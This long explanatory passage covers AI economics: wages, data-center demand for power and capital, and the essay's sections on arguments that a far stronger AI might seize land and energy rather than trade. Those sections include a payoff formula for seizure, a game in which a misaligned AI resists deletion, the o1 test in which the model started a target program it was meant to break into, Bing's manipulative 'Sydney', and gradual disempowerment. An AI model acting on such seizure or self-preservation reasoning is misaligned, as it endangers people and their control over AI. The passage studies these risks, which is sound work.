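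He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. He considers the first figure somewhat low because it reflects his hope that technology will keep raising the value of human work. He guessed both figures rather than calculating them from the formula. The 20-year figure also seems to depend more on capital than on land. If AIs multiply much faster than railroads and factories, the economy could be in the first row of the table long before it reaches any physical limit. Even then, people could live on other income, as he and his colleagues argued in *Life after work*.

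### What limits AI in 2026

People are fairly safe from being outbid for now if chips are the main constraint on AI. But if AI is already running into limits on scarce resources that people also need, such as land and energy, then people are already competing with it for them.

Chips and the equipment around them are the largest cost of building AI data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that pays for computing equipment, and the rest for the buildings and power supply. Chips are scarce enough that the price of renting one rose in early 2026, as Epoch AI reported. Data centers' demand for chips has also driven up prices and hurt the makers of cars and personal computers, as Krugman (2026) describes in *AI Versus Everything Else*, but people can live without a new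 laptop.

Electricity matters more than land. A 200-megawatt campus draws as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, and does so almost constantly. In the March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh put existing data center capacity in the United States at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction. He found that access to electricity, not land, was the limit for large training centers in many places, because connecting to the grid and getting permits can take several years. In the September draft, he projects that builders will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. That much capacity would draw as much power as roughly 140 to 180 million homes, about as many as the country has.

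Data centers can also afford to pay far more for power than households can. If electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and equipment lasts five years, the 200-megawatt campus spends about $140 million a year on power and $1.1 billion on replacing equipment. Doubling the price of power would raise its total costs by about a tenth, but it would double a family's electricity bill. So scarce chips protect people less than Smith suggests. They limit how much power AI can use, but each chip is so valuable that its owner will pay much higher prices to keep it running.

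Data centers' effects on prices are visible but small so far. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds that data centers bring lasting increases in local employment and house prices, use more of the public water supply, and eventually push up electricity prices. A Brookings analysis, which accounts for data centers tending to go to places that were already growing, finds that home prices rise by 2 to 5 percent after the first large one arrives, with roughly 100 to 200 new jobs in a typical county and no change in wages. Price increases of this size hurt tenants who don't get one of the jobs, but they don't amount to a Malthusian crisis.

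Today's shortages may also have little to do with the one Barnett fears. Substations, power lines and permits are scarce because they take years to produce, but investment can supply more of them, so in his formula they belong to K, not W. Sunlight is closer to a fixed resource, and Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that people use only about 0.1 percent of what reaches the Earth. But after only ten doublings, energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet, including what now falls on farms. Ten times as much sunlight would allow only three or four more doublings.

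### Competition for savings

Data centers also compete with everything else for money. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, investment by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, exceed what their operations bring in. He projects about $10.3 trillion of spending on American data centers between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.63 percent of national output a year, a larger share than building the railroads or the interstate highways took.

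The economist Paul Krugman argues that spending on data centers already comes at the expense of other investment. When nearly everyone who wants a job has one, an economy can't easily build more of everything, so a surge of borrowing for data centers raises interest rates until other borrowers cancel projects. An extra point of interest hardly matters to someone buying chips, which lose their value within a few years anyway, but it matters a great deal to someone building apartments that will take 30 years to pay off.

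As evidence, he shows that since early 2023, investment in computing equipment and software has risen as a share of the economy while all other investment has fallen. Other investment did not fall this way during the technology boom of the 1990s, and he attributes the difference mostly to money from abroad. He also points out that the tax code subsidizes data centers, so the shift may not reflect what the economy needs.

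The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, since interest rates and construction depend on many other things. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) provides some support for the mechanism. In its model of the boom, the interest rate on safe assets rises by about half a percentage point, which would add about $1,500 a year to the interest on a new $300,000 mortgage. But Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that investment in AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all of America's economic growth in the last quarter of 2025. That could mean that AI was holding up an otherwise stagnant economy, or that it caused the rest to stagnate.

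A few days later, in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) considered what this means for workers. He says he is following Ricardo, who raised a similar worry about machinery in 1821. The average American worker uses about $700,000 worth of buildings and equipment, so $8 billion invested in the usual way supports more than 10,000 jobs. An $8 billion data center employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. Krugman estimates that Van Nieuwerburgh's $10 trillion will employ about ten million fewer workers than it would have elsewhere.

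He expects the ten million people to compete for other jobs, which lowers wages, rather than become unemployed. The United States has around 160 million workers, so if the equipment for ten million of them never gets built, everyone has about 6 percent less to work with. With b at 0.3, as in the example above, a rough calculation suggests that wages end up about 2 percent lower than they would have been. This leaves out any productivity gains from AI and the wages of the people who build data centers and chips. Krugman had been skeptical of large effects on labor as recently as June. A 2 percent loss is worth worrying about, but it would still leave wages far above subsistence.

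Crowding out matters more for Barnett's argument if it continues. In the worked example with a thousandfold increase in labor, wages fall to half their old level if factories, roads and tools multiply along with AI, but closer to 6 percent if AI absorbs the savings that would have paid for them.

### How people could avoid being outbid

Moravec's first answer was ownership because, he observed, workers can lose their jobs to something more efficient, but shareholders remain owners until they sell. In *The Age of Robots* he cites the engineer James Albus's proposal to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. He also suggests gradually lowering the retirement age toward birth, until taxes on robot companies pay everyone a pension.

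People in the valley who earned a tenth of a basket in wages lived well because they owned the land, but any of them could ruin themselves by selling it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the temptation to sell to be strong. An AI can earn more from a field than a person can, so it can offer a high price, and people may be less patient than machines. They suggest that the law might have to stop people from selling their land to AIs and give people permanent rights to a certain amount of energy. They call the result a human "reservation".

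A guaranteed income could serve the same purpose, but only if it kept pace with the prices of land and energy. Suppose the government pays everyone $20,000 a year, and they spend half of it on rent and heating. If those prices triple, the same standard of living would cost $40,000. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes a third option, which is to steer technology. New technology could also reduce the income people need to live on, which would make an income guarantee cheaper.

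The money for such payments could come from taxing land. Taxing work or investment usually discourages it, but a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if the gains from AI end up with the owners of fixed resources, a government can tax those gains and share them out without making the economy less productive. A tax on land rent would also be hard to escape, because landowners can't move their land to another country the way a company can move its servers. Moravec worried that communities which taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them away, and in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* he proposed international rules that would make companies pay taxes to the people living around them.

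Governments could also limit how much land and power data centers use, as Smith recommends. Local governments already have some say. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that competition for large sites, grid connections and permits gives regions new leverage to demand investments in return. But a strict limit can also leave people with less. In the valley, a ban on machines would have restored the old wage but left everyone with one basket instead of 2.6. Landowners are best off with many machines, while people who own nothing may be best off with few, so a limit partly substitutes for sharing out the land.

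Korinek and Stiglitz doubted in 2017 that anyone could halt AI, because a graduate student might build a superintelligence in a garage. That scenario looks less likely now that a leading developer needs billion-dollar data center campuses that draw as much power as a city. Such campuses are easy to find and can't run without a grid connection. If one country limited these campuses, developers could still build them in another.

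Finally, AI could get its resources from space. Moravec expected high taxes on Earth to push heavy industry there, where a small "seed" colony could turn an asteroid into a factory. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so space has far more energy than people are likely to need.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* explains why even this would not end scarcity for a population that keeps growing. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and the two-hundredth year of expansion, it grows at most eightfold, while a population that doubles every ten years grows about a thousandfold. Energy runs short even sooner. If AI's energy use doubled every two years, it would go from matching all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to matching the sun's entire output in about 62 years.

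Moravec proposed reserving Earth for humans, so that those who stayed would not have to win that race. Anyone who wanted to become vastly more powerful would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave. Like the reservation that Korinek and Stiglitz propose, this works only if AIs far more capable than people continue to respect human property. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming this.

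## The case that a far stronger AI would take resources and not trade for them

An AI that wanted a farm could buy it, outbid everyone else for it, or take it without paying. Most economic models of AI leave out the last option. Some writers expect a far stronger AI to take the farm because it would value the farm more than anything the farmer could offer in exchange, not because it would hate the farmer.

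### What traders keep if they refuse a deal

In Hendrickson's example, the farmer Betty was sure of her ten carrots only because Adam would leave her and her field alone if she turned down his offer.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* finds the same hidden condition in Ricardo's original example, in which England and Portugal trade cloth for wine. Without trade, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit of each, and Portugal needs 170. Both can save hours by specializing, and neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than working alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make whatever it makes at the lower opportunity cost, because that would give him the most cloth and wine. But he would decide how much the Portuguese received, because they could no longer refuse his terms.

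Smith's doctor relies on the same condition. She can sell appointments that AI is too busy to handle, but only if nobody deprives her of her home, food or freedom.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' argument that superintelligences would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth catches so small a fraction of the sun's light that the same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault would not miss $77, but that gives him no reason to send it to any particular stranger. Likewise, a superintelligence that was collecting all of the sun's light would lose a little by leaving a gap for Earth, and would leave one only if it wanted something the gap provided.

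Yudkowsky compares trading goods to a superintelligence for sunlight to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if the cookie were worth more than that to Arnault, he wouldn't pay $77 if he could get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence could use the sunlight to make whatever people were offering. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that people could produce more from a patch of sunlight than an AI that took it could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did.

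*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with Yudkowsky's conclusion but corrects his examples. He writes that Ricardo's law doesn't keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrive. According to the essay, the law never applied to horses, because they couldn't refuse to work. He also writes that the law doesn't imply Europeans could get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. It does imply that, but Europeans might have become richer still by taking the land. Colonists bought furs and deerskins for generations while they took more and more territory. The essay adds that a strong enough AI could force people to work, so even if people made the best use of the sunlight, they might not keep anything they produced.

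An AI that cared about people even slightly could choose to keep them alive, because doing so would use very little of the solar system's energy. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he argues that people's safety would then depend on the AI caring about them, which developers would have to build in, and he doubts that they can.

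The $77 comparison also describes a late stage, when an AI can already expand into space. Before then, Earth's land and energy are all it can reach, and leaving them to people would mean giving up a far larger share of its income.

Yudkowsky's argument requires at least one AI that never stops seeking more resources. One objection is that AIs might stop once they have enough, as many people stop working. He answers that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. As evidence that training produces persistence, he describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, but the model found a way to start it and got the answer anyway. The test shows persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that an AI would seek unlimited energy.

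### Hamburgers and cat videos

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short essay from the 2010s, measures trade and seizure in the same unit, joules of energy.

| Energy needed (joules) | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI | 5 | 20 |

A person can make two hamburgers with 20,000 joules or a cat video with 10,000, while the AI can make two hamburgers with 10 joules or a cat video with 20. If the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, each side uses half the energy it would have needed to make what it receives, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts.

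But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on one. Trade saves it 10 joules, while taking the person's energy would give it 10,000.

Suppose the AI becomes ten times more efficient at making both. Each trade will then save it 1 joule instead of 10, but that 1 joule will still make half a video. The person's 10,000 joules will make 5,000 videos instead of 500. In this example, self-improvement therefore leaves the value of trading with people unchanged, while the value of taking their energy grows without limit.

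Whether taking is worth the risk depends on the odds. It pays when

p × R > T + C

where p is the chance of success, R is what the AI would gain by taking, T is the trade it would give up, and C is what it expects to lose in the attempt.

If the person makes 100 videos a day, T is 1,000 joules a day and R is 1,000,000. If the AI lost only the trade when an attempt failed, it would gain on average by taking the resources at any chance of success above 1 in 1,000. (The essay says 1 in 50,000, but that would be right only if a whole day's trade were worth a single video.) If the attempt also used up 500,000 joules, the chance would have to be above 50.1 percent. In this example, the energy used in the conflict provides almost all of the person's protection, and trade adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the required chance.

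But a one-time loss would do little to deter a patient AI. Over 1,000 days, with the same 500,000 joules at stake, a 0.15 percent chance of success would be enough to justify an attempt. The threat of losing future income would deter it more. If the AI earned as much as it hoped to take, and would lose all of that income if it failed, it would need slightly better than even odds of success over any length of time.

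Strong countries mostly trade with weak ones today, and the economist Garett Jones has suggested that superintelligences would do the same. *AGI and War* replies that human work currently accounts for most of the value of production, so a conqueror who kills people destroys most of what he wanted to take. With AGI, human work would no longer account for most of that value. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds that countries are rarely better than their neighbors at everything, seldom plan very far ahead, and have to persuade their own citizens to fight.

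### When trade pays better than taking

An AI that cared nothing for people would have more reason to trade with them under four conditions, and growing capability affects each differently.

- Conflict is costly. A more capable AI would expect to win more often and lose less, unless human defenses improved as quickly.
- Someone enforces property rights. Many AIs of similar strength could punish a thief among them, but an AI that pulled far ahead of the rest could ignore them.
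- Making and keeping agreements is cheap. AI can translate, write contracts and check that both sides keep them. But the trouble of handing a job to a person, which Newman stressed, would matter more as AI got faster at doing the job itself.
- People supply something that AI can't produce more cheaply with the same resources. Such things become rarer as AI improves, though AIs trained on human writing might conceivably come to prefer that humans do certain tasks.

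People who have nothing left to sell must rely on the first two. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If that assumption is wrong, an AI would face much more complicated trade-offs.

### Giving AI something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that the law could change those trade-offs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs of roughly human ability that are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what people want. Today an AI is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. A misaligned AI would have reason to resist, so each side would have reason to disable the other first. Salib and Goldstein use made-up payoffs to show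 the problem:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, even though each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment don't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose.

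A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem either. It would benefit the AI and disadvantage people, so people would be tempted to abolish the right later, and the AI would know that.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. In their model, each side gains 3 from each deal, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

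Courts could fine an AI that had money, or bar it from certain kinds of business. In *The case for AI property rights*, guive imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and can take a job, invest its pay and buy paperclips. A revolt would put its savings at risk. guive concedes that some goals would lead an AI to rebel no matter what rights it had.

The figure of 1,667 deals makes peace look safer than it is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which values later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed. But if each deal were worth even 0.1 percent less than the one before, all future deals together would be worth only 3,000, less than the gain from attacking, no matter how many there were. The model also treats what an attacker wins as a single payment, although a captured power station would produce electricity every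 day. If the captured resources earned 3 or more in the time each deal takes, the total gains from trade would never catch up with those from attacking.

Peace isn't guaranteed even with the original numbers. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

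Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Research has found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups of people with similar abilities whose work is valuable to each other.

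### When people have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing to offer. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than people at every task. If it is short of chips, it may still hire people to maintain its servers, because it would otherwise have to use compute to control robots. In return, it could give them something it can produce with little effort, such as a vaccine formula.

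If the AI is short of energy, however, people use energy it needs and accomplish less with it than the AI would. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, so that chips became the limit again. Even then, better robots would make human work less valuable to it.

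Trade could also stop protecting people before it ended. In the model, an AI that expects fewer than 1,667 further deals does better by attacking. People who saw that point approaching would have reason to attack first, and the AI could anticipate this. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation works only if the game has no fixed number of rounds. Steady progress toward AI that needs nothing from people would come close to setting a last round.

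They also oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power would undermine the bargain. They suggest making contract and property rights conditional on AIs not improving themselves without human oversight. But a company could order its AI to design a stronger successor, which would shift the balance of power just as much. They don't think rights would make any difference against an AI that could easily defeat humanity and needed nothing from it.

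### Bargaining instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett is pessimistic about wages but expects AIs and people to live together peacefully. He thinks AIs will work, earn money and buy what they want, while people live on other income. In his view, trying to seize everything would be risky, and a very capable AI could get rich legally. He doesn't consider peace certain. If AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent.

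His argument applies even if human work is worth nothing, because fighting an opponent with nothing to sell can still bring heavy losses. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 percent of everything, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent on average from fighting, so both prefer any agreement that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

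The peace terms people could get become worse as AI gets stronger. If AI would win a war 99 percent of the time and the war would destroy only 1 percent of the resources at stake, it could expect about 98 percent from fighting, so people could keep at most about 2 percent in a deal. That share of the solar system's energy would be far more than they could use, but the same share of the Earth would not be enough for everyone alive today. Eight billion people living as densely as people in Bangladesh would take up about 4 percent of the world's land.

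Barnett says that rational opponents go to war mainly when they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a deal, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AI. But Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the first two are especially likely. AI's abilities are hard to measure and its inner workings hard to interpret, and a sudden improvement could overturn the balance of power a deal relied on.

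Self-improvement makes trust especially difficult. Suppose people and an AI are evenly matched and agree to split all resources equally, but within a year the AI will be strong enough to win a war 95 percent of the time. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the AI could then expect 76 percent from fighting, so people could keep at most 24 percent. They could expect 40 percent by fighting now. People might therefore attack first, even if the AI sincerely promised not to use its new strength. Trade would prevent this only if people expected to gain more from it than the 16 percent they would lose by waiting.

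### Laws that AIs need for themselves

Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry more about whether AIs share their laws than whether AIs share their values. He compares a future with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for friends, low prices and safety from thieves, and don't much mind what the locals believe. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings now and secure property rights in the future could keep many descendants alive among much richer neighbors.

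Retirees would be safest if AIs relied on the laws that protect retirees' property to protect their own property from each other. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why such laws might hold even if AIs cared nothing for people. Law works when a large group commits in advance to defending anyone a stronger party attacks. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to recruit a majority, and anyone it approached could report it. Those who joined would also set a precedent that others might later use against them.

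How much that precedent matters depends on how much people own. Suppose 100 equally strong AIs own 98 percent of all wealth and people own 2 percent. If the AIs seized the people's property and divided it up, each would become about 2 percent richer. An AI would be foolish to join in if that raised its own risk of later losing everything by more than two percentage points. If people owned half of everything, the seizure would double each AI's wealth, and the added risk would have to exceed 50 percentage points to deter an AI from joining.

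The law would therefore protect a small human fortune better than a large one. This is a problem for people because they will own nearly everything when AIs first become strong. In Korinek's model, keeping all the property saves people from being outbid, but it would also give AIs the most to gain from robbing them.

The protection disappears if one AI becomes stronger than all the others combined, since it wouldn't need accomplices. It also weakens if people and AIs are easy to tell apart, because AIs could then rob only people, without any AI fearing that it would be next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends the same laws for everyone and a wide variety of AIs and human-machine combinations. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's plan to deny AIs some of the rights that people have, and with the human reservation that Korinek and Stiglitz suggest.

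Barnett suggests that AIs may want a society that protects those who can no longer earn a living, because they too will become obsolete as better AIs replace them. This would help people only if AIs put humans in the same group as themselves.

History is only partly reassuring. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that even hated minorities have usually fared better under the law than they would have without it, but admits that this is an impression and not the result of careful study. Salib and Goldstein mention a less encouraging case, the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. This damaged the country's trade and scared off foreign merchants, but the king and the nobles could do little to stop it. The merchants couldn't turn to the law for protection because the Inquisition was itself a court.

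## The case that people lose control by lawful steps

A court protects people only as long as they have some say over its rules and officials. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose that say through many ordinary decisions to hand work to AI, each sensible for whoever made it. This could happen without a coup or a theft, even if every AI did what its owner wanted. The result would be human disempowerment, the loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future.

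Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people tolerably well. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and none of them can run without people's work, attention and consent. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that could do without people.

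### What each institution needs from people

A woman in a rich city can buy coffee because someone pays her to work, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they want her money. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, so consumers like her decide most of what the economy produces. If AI does the work instead, workers lose that income and have less influence over what gets produced.

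Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people live well, perhaps better than now, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the second, they struggle to get necessities. AI might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that feed people because other customers pay better.

Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he said rejected both violence and sex. Once AIs write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any human.

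Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later AIs. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

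Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. They add that in South Korea and Taiwan, autocrats' investment in education helped bring democracy within two generations. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Duvenaud points out that anyone who wants to seize power today must win over many soldiers, whereas an automated army would obey whoever had administrator access.

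Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because democracies spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work but do vote. This suggests that political rights can outlast economic value, at least while workers expect to retire one day. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to matter less, even if elections continue, as politicians rely on AI to draft laws that few people can follow and governments lose practical reasons to give voters what they want.

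### How a loss in one place spreads

Suppose AI replaces most of a country's accountants. Their income taxes disappear, and taxes on the AI company make up the difference. The finance ministry now has a reason to favor the company, so it drops a rule that a human must sign every audit. More accountants lose their jobs, and students stop learning accounting. Within a generation, few people could audit the company even if the law required a human to do it.

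In this account, people lose control even though no AI wants power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that money, laws and attitudes influence one another whether or not the influence is good for people. For example, tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape legislation and public opinion. Attitudes can also change the economy. People attached to AI companions might campaign for AIs to be allowed to own property. If they succeeded, some of what AIs earn would no longer belong to any human.

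Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would move the problem. Citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Duvenaud expects such payments to make politics more bitter. People who earn their own living usually lose nothing when a neighbor succeeds, but when everyone lives on shares of a fixed budget, a larger share for one group means less for the rest, and lobbying becomes the only way to get ahead. He compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food, though he concedes that they could also campaign together for a bigger budget.

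Duvenaud also thinks a state could not tolerate today's forms of protest if 30 or 40 percent of its people had all day to take part. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that people would then lose their political freedom because they had become too good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed. He added that governments now have to let people move freely so that they can get to work, and that this pressure would disappear too.

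### Two companies, one with people in charge

Competition could push companies to take people out of important decisions. Suppose two retailers, Harbor and Summit, both charge $100 an order. Harbor's managers approve every purchase and price change, and with their salaries and the delays they cause, an order costs Harbor $95. Summit lets an AI make these decisions, and an order costs it $91. If Summit cuts its price to $94, it still makes $3 an order. Harbor can match the price and lose $1 an order, or keep its price and lose its customers.

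Even without a price war, Harbor's managers would come to matter less. If Summit grows by 30 percent a year and Harbor by 20 percent, Summit will be five times as large after 20 years and 55 times as large after 50. Harbor will have done extremely well by ordinary standards, but by then its managers will control less than 2 percent of the two companies' combined business.

Harbor can keep up if at least one of the following is true:

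- Its managers prevent mistakes that cost Summit at least $4 an order. That is plausible while AI is unreliable, and less so as it improves.
- Customers will pay $4 more to buy from a company that people run.
- The law makes Summit employ managers too, and no foreign competitor can avoid the rule.
- Harbor finds a cheaper form of control, such as having people set its goals and check a sample of the AI's decisions.

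*Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics disagree about the last possibility. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic suggested that keeping people in charge might delay a company only once, with no lasting handicap. If Harbor grew as fast as Summit but always ran six months behind, Summit would never be more than 14 percent larger. Another participant replied that the handicap would last, because a company that spends hours on a meeting can't keep up with rivals whose AIs can simulate one in seconds.

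In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine expect this kind of competition to eliminate jobs within companies from the bottom up. Employers would first stop hiring beginners, then lay off junior staff, then middle managers. In a few companies, the board would eventually replace the chief executive too, though Drago and Laine call this step their most speculative.

### Governments that live on oil

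Drago and Laine think the same process would change how governments treat their citizens. A government that taxes wages collects more when people are healthy and well educated. A government funded by oil collects the same amount either way, so it has a financial reason to maintain its wells, roads and ports but much less reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect, which they call the intelligence curse.

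They give the same answer to people who expect human teachers to keep their jobs because parents prefer them. Parents may still want human teachers, but a state with no use for educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

Oil states vary widely in how well their people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

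Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers' policies depend on what they think threatens their power. Some autocrats share their oil money because they fear that keeping it might provoke a revolt. If AI could detect and stop any revolt, a ruler would have less to fear, and the example of Oman would be less reassuring.

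Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This finding is more encouraging for today's democracies than the term "curse" suggests.

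Norway's example may not be reassuring enough, though, because oil supplies only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still do the country's work. In Saudi Arabia, the figure is 75 percent. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much governments rely on corporate taxes, which made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. They also think AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need some workers and soldiers and have to prepare for the oil to run out.

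### Machines that divert output into copies of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes how people could lose everything in a competitive market that they own. In the model, people own all the companies and electricity, and they can unplug any machine. Machines produce consumer goods and more machines, and every new machine runs the same software as the one that built it. A well-behaved machine builds one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make goods for people.

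Suppose a copying error creates a few machines that each build an average of 1.01 machines, while the others build exactly one replacement. The faulty machines make slightly fewer goods, but their numbers grow by 1 percent each generation. They take over if buyers can't tell the two kinds apart. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay nothing for the faulty machines, so companies have no reason to produce them.

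Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these two. Buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many machines each machine has built. Let h be the true number and a the largest possible error. A well-behaved machine never measures above 1 + a, so buyers can reject anything that does. Even if they destroy everything a rejected machine has built, the number of faulty machines changes in each generation by a factor of

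h × (the chance that the measurement is at most 1 + a)

Suppose the largest measurement error is 10 percent, and errors become steadily rarer toward that limit. Inspectors then have only a 0.5 percent chance of catching a machine that builds 1.01 copies, so such machines still increase by about 0.5 percent per generation. The chance of catching a machine that builds 1.02 copies is 2 percent, which is just enough to make such machines die out. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation always spreads unless the measurement is perfect.

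The only stable outcome is an economy that makes only machines, so many that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself. People still own all the companies and all the electricity, but both have a price of zero, and people consume nothing.

The proof shows which outcome is stable but not how long the economy would take to reach it. In the example, the most successful faulty machines need about 140 generations to double in number. If measurements were ten times as accurate, the machines would need nearly 14,000. People in the model also can't rewrite the software, and a buyer sees only one measurement per machine. A regulator who could compare thousands of measurements and correct the code would do much better. The model therefore gives a strong reason to inspect AIs and fix them quickly, but it doesn't predict what will happen.

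### A household that lives on dividends

Outside that model, owning AI looks like a better protection. If AIs are property, the income they generate belongs to their owners. Suppose a couple earns $90,000 a year from two jobs and $3,000 in dividends from $100,000 of shares, then loses both jobs to AI. Without the shares, they would have no income. If their dividends grow thirtyfold, they receive $90,000 a year, nearly as much as before. If dividends grow only tenfold, they have $30,000 to live on in a much richer world, where land and energy may cost far more.

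The couple has also lost some leverage. When they had jobs, they could quit, and their employers would have noticed. If their shares are in a company worth $10 trillion, they have one vote in 100 million, and a pension fund probably casts it for them. The directors can lawfully reinvest the profits for decades without paying a dividend, and a legislature can lawfully raise the tax on dividends. If a payment doesn't arrive, the couple needs a court to order it and officials to enforce the order, so they depend on a government that no longer needs their work.

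Duvenaud compares people in this position to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he knows, they became slightly poorer while the country grew rich.

The comparison is a little unfair to shareholders, because a share in an AI company entitles its owner to part of the new wealth, whereas owning a field gave no one a stake in the cotton mills. But people have to be able to buy the right shares. When Duvenaud gave the interview in August 2025, two of the leading AI companies, Anthropic and xAI, were private, so ordinary investors could not buy their shares directly.

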